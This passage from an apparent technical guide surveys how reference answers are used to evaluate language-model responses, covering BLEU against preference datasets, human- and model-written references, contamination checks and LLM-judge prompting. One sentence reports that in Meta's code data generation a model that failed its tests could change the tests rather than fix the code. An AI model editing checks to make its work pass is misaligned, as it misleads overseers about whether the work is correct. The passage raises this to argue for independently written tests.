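A model with a low BLEU score can still produce good responses. The model trained by Preference Ranking Optimization scored only 21.54 out of 100, but annotators in the same project judged its responses about as good as the preferred responses from the dataset. They declared a tie in 56% of cases, favored the model in 22.5% and favored the preferred response in 21%.

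This evidence is limited because it comes from only six methods applied to one model. Six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.59, in either direction, more than a fifth of the time. Song and colleagues also extended the dataset with responses from Alpaca in one version and ChatGPT in another, and trained models on both. The same calculation gives correlations of −0.16 and 0.08 for these versions, so BLEU seems closer to uninformative than to reliably wrong.

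The evaluation scores also come from a reward model rather than a person. The team used separate reward models for training and evaluation, so they didn't test a method on the same scores it had learned to raise. But before averaging the evaluation scores, they passed them through a sigmoid function, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. A different choice of the unknown constant for each prompt could therefore change the models' ranking by average reward, a problem that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues warned about for such transformations.

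BLEU may still be useful for open-ended prompts, since Chang and colleagues had much better results when strong language models supplied the references. The dataset's own preferred responses are riskier references because their quality varies widely. *CLHA* (2024) proposes a later training method for the same data, which estimates the noise and adjusts training to allow for it. BLEU makes no such adjustment when preferred responses are the references, so a poor one counts as much as a good one.

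## Supplying the missing reference answers

An evaluator who doesn't trust the preferred responses as references can have other models or people write new reference answers to the prompts and still keep the rest of the dataset. The evaluator can then use the votes to check whether scores based on the new references pick the same responses as people do.

### References written by other models

Chang and colleagues tried this with Chatbot Arena data. They removed ties and any records in which the prompt or either response was shorter than 10 words or longer than 512 tokens. They randomly sampled 1,000 of the remaining records, dropped 100 that didn't fit their task categories, and had nine language models answer the other 900 prompts. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 that all nine had answered.

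The team then checked how often users had voted for the response with the higher BLEU score, computed against one or more of the new reference answers. This was a fair test of the references because the votes weren't used to produce them.

| Method of choosing the winner | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very weak model | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
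| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results, and the appendix doesn't show which is right. BLEU with five references scores 1.4 or 3.4 points lower. Each rate in the table has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is at least close to a model trained to predict preferences.

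This result is much better than ROUGE's on Reddit summaries or BLEU's on Anthropic's data. The prompts and responses also differed, but the comparison suggests that poor references caused much of the trouble in those cases. The very weak model's references support this, because using them worked less well than picking the longer response.

In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The winning response had the same headings for the two languages as the reference and the same figure of 6.1 billion, so following the instruction and getting the number right both raised its BLEU score. ROUGE and BERTScore matched users' preferences about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score worked better than either alone, even with a single reference from Claude.

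These results call for caution because the responses came from 2023 models, which varied widely in quality, and closeness scores work best when the differences are large. With ties removed, the test can't show whether BLEU gives similar scores to equally good responses. Nobody checked the references for accuracy, either. Comparing responses to a set of references can identify the better one on average even if some references are wrong, but those errors are a problem when scoring individual responses.

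### Reference length and mathematics

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers made better references than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, even though Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time and Claude eleventh. Chang and colleagues attribute this to length. Gemini's answers were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses in the pairs, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, agreement tended to fall as the gap in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). The team argues that a long reference contains so many n-grams missing from the responses that the informative ones no longer stand out.

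The brevity penalty probably adds to the problem. Suppose one response is 10% longer than the other, and the reference is 4.5 times as long as the shorter one. The penalties are exp(1 − 4.5), or 0.030, for the shorter response and exp(1 − 4.5/1.1), or 0.045, for the longer one. If their n-gram precisions are equal, the longer response scores 50% higher. With a reference only 1.6 times as long as the shorter response, it would score 16% higher. Adding references of other lengths helps, since the penalty depends only on the reference closest in length to the response.

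The effect of the choice of references is easier to see in training. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to raise its BLEU score on 1,000 difficult prompts, using one set of references at a time. The model averaged 34.3 over four benchmarks before training, 42.4 after training with Claude's references, and only 34.6 after training with Gemini's. Part of the reason may be that the model could write at most 512 tokens per response during training, while Gemini's references averaged 670.

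With 5,000 prompts and a mix of human-written and model-written references, the same model reached 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training on a reward model's scores. Two of the researchers then compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. Both figures count ties in favor of the BLEU-trained model, so 52.5% is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. Still, the model didn't produce nonsense, which training to maximize word overlap could easily have caused.

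BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning when the team repeated the test on 18,219 records with Claude's references. They think this is probably because equivalent expressions can look different. Suppose the reference is "The answer is 1/2." and BLEU splits text at slashes and punctuation. The wrong response "The answer is 3/2." shares six of its seven tokens with the reference. The correct response "The answer is 0.5." shares four of its five and also gets a brevity penalty. More references would help only if one of them used decimals. It is better to extract the final answer and check whether it equals the correct one.

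### References written by people

A model that writes references may make the same mistakes as the models under test. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested human-written references for 438 instructions covering 11 kinds of task. They took the instructions and answers for eight of these from No Robots, a public human-written dataset, and hired experts to write them for the other three, which involve scientific text.

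For each instruction, the team sampled responses from four of 32 language models and paired each with the response of a fixed baseline model, Llama 3.1 405B, which gave 1,752 pairs. They sampled equally from responses longer and shorter than the baseline's to avoid a link between length and quality. Four annotators judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer.

A method's score was how often its choice matched the most common choice among three of the four annotators, averaged over the four ways of leaving one out. By this measure, the annotators agreed with each other 67.0% of the time.

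Adding the human-written answer to an LLM judge's prompt raised agreement with human annotators from 66.2% to 67.9% for the best judge, Llama 3.1 70B. It also helped GPT-4 Turbo (64.8% to 66.4%) and GPT-4 (59.4% to 62.6%). The smallest judge, another Llama 3.1 model, fell from 58.7% to 56.8%. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a model must be capable enough to use a reference. The best judge had little room to improve further on this measure, since it already agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

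The average hides large differences between tasks, which the table shows for the best judge.

| Task | No reference | Human-written reference | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Generating text | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Extraction | 69.7% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
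| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% | 69.9% |
| Summarization | 68.0% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.5% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |

The reference mostly helped on prompts that narrow down the answer, as expected, and hurt on brainstorming prompts. It also helped on text generation, which is more surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that references made judges worse at evaluating stories. The gain may be specific to this judge, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both did about a point worse on generation prompts with the reference.

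The fact-checking result is the oddest, because a correct answer should help most there. The references don't seem to be at fault. A simple method that picked the response whose embedding was more similar to that of the same human-written answer agreed with annotators 71.5% of the time. The answers evidently contained useful information that the judge didn't use, so the judge's instructions for using a reference may matter as much as the reference itself.

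The team also built a combined method that uses the approach that worked best for each task, and it reached 69.4% agreement. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the approaches on the same pairs they used to evaluate the method.

### Human-written or model-written references

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with references from GPT-4 Turbo. Every LLM judge agreed with people more often when given the human-written references, but ROUGE and embedding similarity worked better with the model-written ones.

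The team attributes the second result to models writing more like each other than like people. When a person wrote the reference, both responses in a pair differ from it in style, and an overlap metric can't separate those differences from differences in content. A model-written reference removes much of this noise, but it also raises the scores of responses that sound like a model. An LLM judge can ignore wording, and it probably benefits more from a human answer because that answer adds content a model might not have produced.

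Human-written answers were much less useful as baseline responses. When the researchers asked the judges to compare model responses with the human answers, every judge strongly preferred the models' responses. The researchers think the judges were responding to style and may have overlooked correctness. They recommend giving the judge a human answer as context while it compares two model responses.

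### Editing the preferred response

A person can also correct the preferred response. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators did this when collecting training data. They compared two responses, then improved the preferred one by editing it or giving the model feedback. Some records therefore contain three responses, with the edited one ranked first. But this ranking is still relative, so the edited response may not be good enough to serve as a reference.

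The Chinese company Baichuan used a rule closer to what an evaluator needs. According to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), its annotators ranked several responses to a prompt and had to modify the best one if it didn't meet a set standard. This adds an absolute judgment to the ranking, because a top-ranked response left unmodified also met the standard in the annotator's opinion.

Wang and colleagues report that early in the HelpSteer3 project, many editors ignored the other annotators' feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. When the researchers inspected disagreements between the two groups, the feedback writers were right much more often. Editors had a reason to overlook serious problems because fixing them took time, while the feedback writers lost nothing by pointing them out.

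The researchers had such tasks redone, which gave them 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one. On average, bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters, and good edits lengthened it by about 33. Deleting a doubtful passage is easier than finding the right information to replace it. This is dangerous for a reference answer because a shorter text with no visible mistakes can look complete while omitting something essential.

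Wang and colleagues call an edit bad if it departs from the feedback, but such an edit doesn't always make the answer worse. In their published example, the user's whole prompt is "Tourism marriage", and the feedback asks only for the removal of a generic point about unique experiences. The bad edit also adds that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad to avoid paperwork. Someone planning a wedding might well prefer that version. An evaluator should therefore have a third person judge the edited text, rather than assume it is good because the editor followed instructions.

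### Converting one record

In the invented record about apple slices, the preferred response is "Toss the slices in lemon juice and keep them in a sealed container." To turn this record into a test item, an evaluator first has to decide what sort of answer the prompt allows.

If the prompt has a checkable answer, such as a number or a program that must pass tests, the evaluator can store the answer or the tests and may not need the preferred response. The benchmark MT-Bench has references only for prompts of this kind, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. If the prompt asks for a translation or summary, the evaluator should store the source text with the reference so that a judge can check claims the reference leaves out. The apple question falls between these cases and an open-ended request, because several methods work but the evaluator can check the facts about each. For a poem or a list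 of ideas, a rubric will usually be more useful than a reference.

If the preferred response is mostly right, editing it is quickest. The apple response, for example, needs little more than a mention of the fridge. If both responses are poor, the writer should start again, because an edited bad answer tends to keep its original structure. The reference should also be about as long as a good response to the prompt, given what happened with Gemini's long answers.

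Someone other than the writer should check the reference against a source. Wang and colleagues explain that the judge model wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench and people then verified them. Programs need tests from an independent author, because passing tests that were changed to fit a program doesn't verify it as a reference. When Meta generated code for training, a model wrote both the solutions and the tests, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that after a failure the model could fix the code or change the tests.

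Automatic quality scores can help an evaluator decide which responses to check first. For example, He and colleagues had a language model rate responses from 0 to 9. But these scores can't replace the check. Meta found that its reward model and a Llama-based rater often disagreed about which samples were high quality.

The evaluator should add acceptable answers that use other methods, such as soaking the slices in salted water. Rewording the lemon juice advice would help BLEU but give an LLM judge no new information. The other responses in the dataset and answers from several current models are good sources of alternatives.

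*REAM♯* (2021) describes an earlier way to supply references for open-ended conversation. Annotators kept a relevant candidate answer if it raised a reliability score for the reference set. Otherwise they edited it and checked the score again, giving up after a fixed number of attempts. This kept out answers that didn't help the metric, but a good answer can also fail to raise the score. For a modern test set, it makes more sense to accept alternatives because they are correct, then measure their effect on agreement.

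The simplest way to handle a follow-up question that depends on earlier turns is to rewrite it so that it stands alone. For example, "How long does that take?" becomes "How long does it take to make a chickpea curry?" If the conversation itself is part of the test, every model should receive the same history, and someone should check that the earlier assistant turns are acceptable.

Meta's procedure for conversations involving tools, such as search engines, avoided the problem during collection. If both candidate messages had major problems, annotators edited one and continued the conversation from the corrected version. Correcting a turn is harder in an existing dataset because the user's next message may not fit the new text. Changing the history also makes the old vote unusable, since the person voted on responses to a different conversation.

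The converted apple record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How to stop apple slices from turning brown | Unchanged |
| First reference | None | "Toss the slices in lemon juice and keep them in a sealed container in the fridge." |
| Second reference | None | "Soak the slices in salted water for ten minutes, rinse them, and keep them in a sealed container in the fridge." |
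| Origin | A model wrote both responses | Name of the model and of the person who edited its response |
| Verification | None | Name of the checker, the source and the date |
| Original vote | Lemon juice preferred | Kept, but not used to test the references |

### Keeping test prompts out of training

Any model under test may already have trained on a public preference dataset's prompts and preferred responses. A new reference that keeps most of a preferred response's wording has the same problem. Wang and colleagues mention that HelpSteer3's editors left most of the opening text of each response unchanged.

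Human-written datasets have the same problem. Lyu and colleagues took some of their 438 instructions from the training portion of No Robots, and Chang and colleagues chose their training data from a pool of 50,000 prompts that includes 7,403 No Robots examples. A model trained on such a pool may have memorized the reference. Conversation logs can also contain test prompts. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant portions of the benchmark AlpacaEval in a public collection of users' conversations with models.

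For the actual benchmark, the team therefore hired people to write 4,258 new instructions and answers, which it kept private. It published a separate set of 430 for developers to use. Models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99, so developers lose little by working with the public one. The team also runs an open-weight judge on its own computers to avoid sending the private test to a commercial model.

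Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, also used private material. Their benchmark has 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, with reference solutions averaging 7,080 words. They publish the scores but not the cases. To check for memorization, they measured the longest run of words that each model's essay shared with the reference solution to its own case and with the solutions to four other cases. The median was 7 words for the essay's own case and 5 for the others. In five essays, the run shared with the essay's own solution was at least twenty words longer than the run shared with the others, and in all five the shared passage was quoted material such as a statute.

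An evaluator can run the same check on any set of reasonably long reference answers. The researchers acknowledge that the check would miss a model that had learned a solution and paraphrased it.

An evaluator who splits a preference dataset into training and test sets has to keep all records from one conversation in the same set, because later prompts contain earlier responses that may be test answers.

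### Testing the references

The main test is agreement with human votes, which Chang and colleagues used. These votes must not have been used to choose the references, because a reference made from the preferred response in a pair, even after editing, would favor that response over the other one.

When a dataset ranks several responses to the same prompt, the evaluator can use the top response as the reference and test on the pairs that don't include it. That leaves 3 of the 6 pairs in a ranking of four responses and 28 of the 36 in a ranking of nine. The evaluator should also use one set of prompts to make choices such as the number of references, and report agreement on another set.

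Agreement rates need a baseline. Picking the longer response matched 65.1% of the Arena votes but only 43.1% of the choices in the study by Lyu and colleagues, where picking the shorter one matched 53.2%. An agreement rate of 66% would therefore be barely better than picking the longer response on the Arena votes, but close to the level of human agreement in the other study. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, since one removed ties and used a single vote for each pair while the other combined several annotators' choices.

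The German law benchmark adds controls that need no votes at all. Three LLM judges grade each essay against the reference solution, and its score is the median of their grades. Zubaer and colleagues also submitted three artificial answers for each case:

- The case's own reference solution scored 100 in all 81 cases.
- The reference solution to a different case scored 0, although an expert had written it in the proper form and with many citations.
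- A repetition of the facts of the case scored 0.

These results show that the judges use the full scale and don't give high scores for legal style alone. But the researchers point out that the controls test only the ends of the scale, where judging is easy. A judge that has the reference solution can spot an answer to a different case without knowing any law. The first control also can't detect a wrong reference, since even a wrong solution matches itself.

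Harder controls would cover the middle of the scale. An evaluator could change one essential detail in a good answer, such as replacing lemon juice with baking soda, and check that the score falls sharply. A correct answer that uses a method missing from the references should still score well. If it doesn't, the references are too narrow or the metric relies on them too heavily.

An evaluator can adapt the wrong-case control to preference pairs by randomly swapping the references between prompts and measuring agreement with the votes again. If agreement hardly falls, the scores mostly measured length or general style and depended little on the content of the references.

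### Bias toward the models that wrote the references

References written by a model are likely to favor that model and related models, which tend to use the same words, structure and methods. The Arena experiment couldn't detect this bias because none of the nine models that supplied references had written the responses in the pairs. Its results support using Claude's answers as references to compare two older models, but not to compare a new Claude model with a new GPT model.

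Editing reduces this bias only as far as the editor changes the text. Human-written references don't favor one developer, but they may favor a model that writes more like the people who wrote them.

To measure the bias, an evaluator can collect references from several developers' models and rank the models under test with each set separately. If a developer's models do better with that developer's references, the improvement measures the bias. The final scores can then leave out references from the same developer as the model being scored, if the remaining sets are about equally strict. Otherwise, using fewer references for some models would make the scores unfair in a new way.

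Zubaer and colleagues corrected for a related bias in their three judges, which were also among the 32 models they tested. They estimated how much higher each judge scored essays by related models than the other two judges scored the same essays, and subtracted the difference. This lowered the scores the three judges received as test models by 1.6 to 2.7 points and changed no model's rank. Other models from the judges' developers lost at most 0.6 points. An evaluator could estimate the bias of references in much the same way.

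### What it costs

Model-written references are cheap. Chang and colleagues paid $237 for Claude's answers to about 50,000 prompts, roughly half a cent each, and $23 for DeepSeek's.

Human judgments cost far more than generated references. The annotators for Lyu and colleagues earned $16 an hour and took about three minutes per judgment, so each judgment cost 80 cents. Four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs would cost about $5,600, while Claude could have written references for all 438 instructions for about $2. Verifying the references is also expensive. If an expert charges $50 an hour and needs 15 minutes per reference, checking 438 costs about $5,500, and checking five per prompt costs up to five times as much.

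The purpose of the evaluation determines how much of this is worth paying for. Several unchecked references from strong models may be enough to rank models that differ widely, as the Arena results suggest. For reporting whether individual responses are correct, one verified reference is more useful than five unverified ones. An existing preference dataset already includes the votes, which would otherwise be one of the largest expenses.

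## How a judge should use a reference answer

An LLM judge can score responses badly even with a good reference if the evaluator tells it to use the reference in the wrong way. The evaluator has roughly three options: tell the judge to look for the response that matches the reference, to treat the reference as one example of a good answer, or to use it only to check facts.

In the invented record about apple slices, the first reference recommends lemon juice, a sealed container and the fridge. Suppose one model suggests soaking the slices in salted water, and another suggests tossing them in baking soda and refrigerating them in a sealed container. A judge that looks for the closest match will probably choose the baking soda answer, which is bad advice. If the judge instead treats the reference as an example, it can accept the salted water, which also solves the user's problem.

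A judge that only checks facts counts a claim against a response if the reference contradicts the claim, but not if the reference omits it. The lemon juice reference doesn't contradict either response, so this judge needs another source to learn that baking soda speeds up browning.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

Matching works best for questions with one correct answer, as long as the evaluator defines what counts as a match. The guidelines for human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2024) are a useful model. Under them, a response is correct if it means the same as one of the references. Extra information doesn't matter unless it is wrong, but "December" is not enough if the reference is "December 20". *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that, for school mathematics problems, using a program to compare the final answer with a key was more precise than any other method it measured.

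A match with the reference is much better evidence that a response is correct than a mismatch is that it's wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers to factual questions but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The study also examined 26 answers that were labeled wrong based on the references but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.291 to 0.339 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.645 to 0.780. A judge can therefore accept a response that agrees with the reference, and look up the facts when the reference doesn't settle whether the response is correct.

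*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. Giving the judges the correct solution cut cases of too much credit by 85% but raised cases of too little credit from 9 to 12. The solution probably helps a judge spot a wrong number but also makes it more likely to reject valid explanations that are worded differently.

### The same references with different instructions

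*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) tested how much the instructions matter. It measured how often a judge picked the response that people had preferred, using 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets. The judges were 11 open models less capable than GPT-4o, and each saw every pair in both orders. Most of the datasets had no references, so GPT-4o wrote them.

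In their matching prompt, they tell the judge to pick the response closer to the reference in meaning and style. In their guided prompt, they present the reference as a successful, factually correct answer and tell the judge to check facts against it, understand what makes it helpful, and consider how closely each response matches that helpfulness. The table compares these prompts with earlier ones and includes a test in which GPT-4o judged using references it had written.

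| Prompt | Average accuracy of 11 open models | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 86.9% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| Judge's own answer as reference, little guidance | 73.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer as reference, little guidance | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| HREF's prompt with a reference | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| Matching | 77.7% | 84.6% |
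| Guided use | 79.1% | 87.6% |

With GPT-4o's references, better instructions raised the open models' accuracy from 74.0% to 79.1%. When the prompt gave little guidance, using GPT-4o's answer as the reference instead of the judge's own raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. This supports the suspicion that the judge in the study by Lyu and colleagues had useful references for fact checking but didn't use them well.

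Guided use of a reference mostly helped weaker judges. Compared with the team's reference-free prompt, it raised Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen 2.5 14B lost almost a point. GPT-4o's answer can give a weak judge information it lacks, but probably adds little when GPT-4o itself is the judge. For GPT-4o, matching was worse than having no reference, perhaps because it replaced the model's own judgment with a cruder test.

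Tests with newer judges also suggest modest benefits from a reference. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three prompts on 48 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges. The prompt with a reference ranked as high as the plain prompt or higher, but the prompt that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning ranked below both.

Two features of the experiment by Shi and colleagues limit what it shows about open-ended prompts. First, the guided prompt includes a rule discouraging content that goes beyond the reference. This rule helps against padding, but a judge following it would also penalize a response about a burn for adding a warning that the reference had missed. Evaluators who want to treat the reference as only one good answer should remove it. Second, the team left out HREF's brainstorming and open-question prompts,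 partly because they are more subjective. References made Lyu and colleagues' best judge less accurate on those prompts, among others.

References also made the judges agree more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to shared grounding. The increase is about what better accuracy would produce, since two independent judges agree on 61% of pairs when each is right 73.7% of the time and on 67% when each is right 79.1% of the time. A reference could also raise agreement by leading every judge to the same mistake, but that isn't needed to explain this increase.

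An evaluator who needs a score for each response can also use the guided prompt for ratings. When the 11 judges rated each response separately from 1 to 5, adding the reference raised the share of pairs they ordered correctly from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

### Better references and more references

Strong judges may still benefit from human-edited references. Shi and colleagues tested this on 319 pairs in which the worse response was written to look appealing. One of the researchers edited GPT-4o's references for 23 of the prompts, without seeing the responses or the human choices. The edits raised GPT-4o's accuracy with the guided prompt from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%.

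This evidence is encouraging but weak. A gain of 1.6 points is about five pairs, and the team had chosen the 23 prompts from those on which GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so GPT-4o's accuracy on them could hardly fall. The gain for GPT-4.1 is somewhat more convincing, although the two models probably make many of the same mistakes. The references were also edited machine-written text, so the result doesn't show that answers written entirely by people would help as much.

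Less capable models can also write useful references. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly 83.2% of the time without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu 2 7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. These weak references did little harm, perhaps because the judge was good enough to ignore their faults.

Using several references helps only if the judge considers them one at a time. When each judge decided separately with each reference and the majority won, average accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into a single prompt lowered accuracy. On four datasets, matching judges averaged 77.0% with one reference, 76.2% when they looked for overall similarity to three, and 74.8% when they looked for the best match to any of the three. The last result is surprising, because accepting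 a match to any reference seems the obvious way to allow for several good answers. It may be too hard for a small model to keep track of five texts at once.

### Revising the response to make a reference

In *RevisEval*, Zhang and colleagues deal with the variety of good answers by creating a reference that resembles the response. A language model revises response y to prompt x according to a criterion a, such as helpfulness, and the judge uses the revised text r* as the reference:

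r* = revise(y, given x and a)

score = judge(y, given x, a and r*)

A judge can see what was wrong with a response by comparing it with its revision. When there are two responses, the method picks one at random for revision. The reviser also sees the other response as guidance, with a warning that it may be imperfect. The judge then compares both responses with the same revision.

The team tested GPT-4 as both reviser and judge on three human preference datasets. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instruction precisely, and MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm cover more general requests. The direct answer in the table is GPT-4's own response to the prompt, written without seeing the responses it would judge.

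| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Direct answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Revised response | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The direct answer helped most on LLMBar, where Zhang and colleagues think there is often a single ideal response, but it made the judge worse on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4's direct answers to the AlpacaFarm prompts also had little in common with the responses, with an average BERTScore of 13.0, compared with 35.7 for the revised texts. A good answer can be a misleading reference if it takes a different approach from the responses being judged, as with the human-written story endings in the same paper.

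Revision also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses on LLMBar. Swapping them changed 17.9% of GPT-4's verdicts without a reference, 11.2% with a direct answer and 7.9% with a revision. On AlpacaFarm, the rate was almost the same with a revision (19.9%) as without a reference (20.0%).

The method needs two model calls instead of one, so the team checked whether extra computation alone would help. A majority vote over three reference-free judgments raised GPT-4's accuracy from 72.6% to 74.9% on LLMBar and from 70.9% to 71.9% on AlpacaFarm. Revision was more accurate on both.

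### Whether a changing reference is a common standard

An example in *RevisEval* shows how a reference answer can mislead a judge. The user asks for the right word group for "Happy, Joyful". One response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other is "Emotions". GPT-4's direct answer, used as the reference, called the words synonyms, so the judge faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first. With the reviser's answer, "Emotions", as the reference instead, the judge picked the second response, as people had.

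The revised text was identical to the winning response, so the reviser had in effect decided the comparison before the judge saw it. The reviser chose correctly in this case, but if they had kept the wording of the worse response, the judge might well have preferred that response.

When a judge scores each response separately against its own reference, the scores may not be comparable. Suppose a weak response about storing apple slices recommends only the fridge, and the reviser adds a sealed container. A better response recommends lemon juice and a sealed container, and the reviser adds the fridge, a second method and an explanation. The weaker response is closer to its revision. Unlike a formula such as BLEU, a judge that also considers the prompt might notice this.

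Comparing both responses in a pair to the same revised text avoids this problem within the pair. It doesn't guarantee consistency across pairs, because comparing model A with model B creates a different reference from comparing model A with model C.

RevisEval revises each response into its own reference, but it uses the same reviser and criterion every time, so the procedure is arguably the common standard. A teacher can likewise correct each essay differently and still grade them all fairly. This argument supports using revision to pick the better of two responses, where agreement with people shows directly whether it works. It is less convincing for scores that people will compare over months, because replacing the reviser would change every reference.

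*Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference can affect scores, even when the reference doesn't depend on the response. The study kept each system's output on a multilingual benchmark fixed and changed only the reference, using alternatives that came from disagreements between annotators. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, changed by 2.00 to 4.95 points, and by up to 7.55 points in one language. The gap between two systems' scores also changed by 2.95 points, and their ranking reversed in Hindi.

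References that depend on the responses could do more damage than this, because their changes might consistently favor one model. An evaluator who publishes scores should therefore use a fixed set of verified references and report how much the scores change with other acceptable ones. Revision is better suited to providing a second opinion on individual pairs. Showing the reviser the verified reference too might keep it from preserving a factual error in the response.

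### Judges that prefer model text

A judge should not score a response by whether it is better than a human-written reference, because all four judges in the study by Lyu and colleagues strongly favored model text in such comparisons. A model could therefore earn a high score by writing in a style that judges like, even if the human answer is more accurate.

Giving the best judge the same human answers as context for comparing two model responses reduced its preference for long responses. The team measured this preference as how often the judge chose the longer response minus how often it chose the shorter one. The team had sampled longer and shorter responses equally, so an unbiased judge should score close to zero. With the human answers, the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

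The rest of the prompt matters too. Lyu and colleagues gave the judge nearly the same guidelines and examples as their human annotators, and it agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Without the examples, agreement fell to 65.6%. Evaluators who test references against the votes in a preference dataset should include the annotators' instructions in the judge's prompt, if they know them.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

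A judge may also ignore the reference because it contradicts what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For each question in four sets of factual questions, they wrote two responses, one agreeing with the original reference and one agreeing with the replacement. The judge then graded both responses against each reference.

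A judge that follows its reference should accept the response that agrees with it and reject the other, even if the reference is false. The researchers measured the difference

accuracy with original references − accuracy with replaced references

which is zero for a judge that follows both equally well. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, while others were plausible alternatives.

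Random replacements caused the largest drops. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The judges' most common error was rejecting a response that clearly matched the replacement reference. When the team instead replaced the reference with an answer that the judge itself treated as correct, the drop almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges could do the task but didn't apply references that conflicted with their own answers.

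Stronger instructions helped only partly, reducing GPT-4o's drop from 37.3 to 22.5 points on one set of general questions. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop from 48.7 to 66.2 points on the science questions with random replacements, but helped when the replacements were plausible.

Newer reasoning models do much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost at most 13.8, while the standard version lost up to 49.3. So this looks largely like a weakness of older or simpler judges, at least for factual questions, the only kind Lee and colleagues tested.

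Evaluators want a judge to follow the reference if a fact has changed since the judge's training, such as when a company has a new chief executive. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will reject correct responses that it might accept if it ignored the reference. Mistakes in references therefore do more damage as judges follow references more closely. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having the judge report any conflict between the reference and its own knowledge, so that a person can check the reference.

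### References the judge writes itself

An evaluator without references can have the judge answer the prompt first and then grade responses against its own answer. This takes little extra work and can stop the judge from accepting whatever it reads. But if the judge's answer is wrong, the judge may reject correct responses and accept those that make the same mistake.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and conversation. Without references, a judge's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to grade other models' answers to it. Using the judge's own answers as references raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This makes it easier to choose a judge, because the evaluator can look for the model that answers best, but it also makes the judge less reliable on questions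 it can't answer.

Independent references can remove this limit. For *No Free Labels* (2025), finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with answers and graded models' responses. Without a correct reference, judges agreed well with these experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Giving them the expert-written references largely fixed this. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise found that models given a reference could grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly. It also found no significant tendency for judges with a reference to favor their own answers, as models often do without one.

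For prompts that most models answer well, a reference that the judge writes itself may be good enough. An independent reference is most worth paying for when the test is meant to find questions the best models can't answer, because the judge probably can't answer them either.

### Judging without any reference

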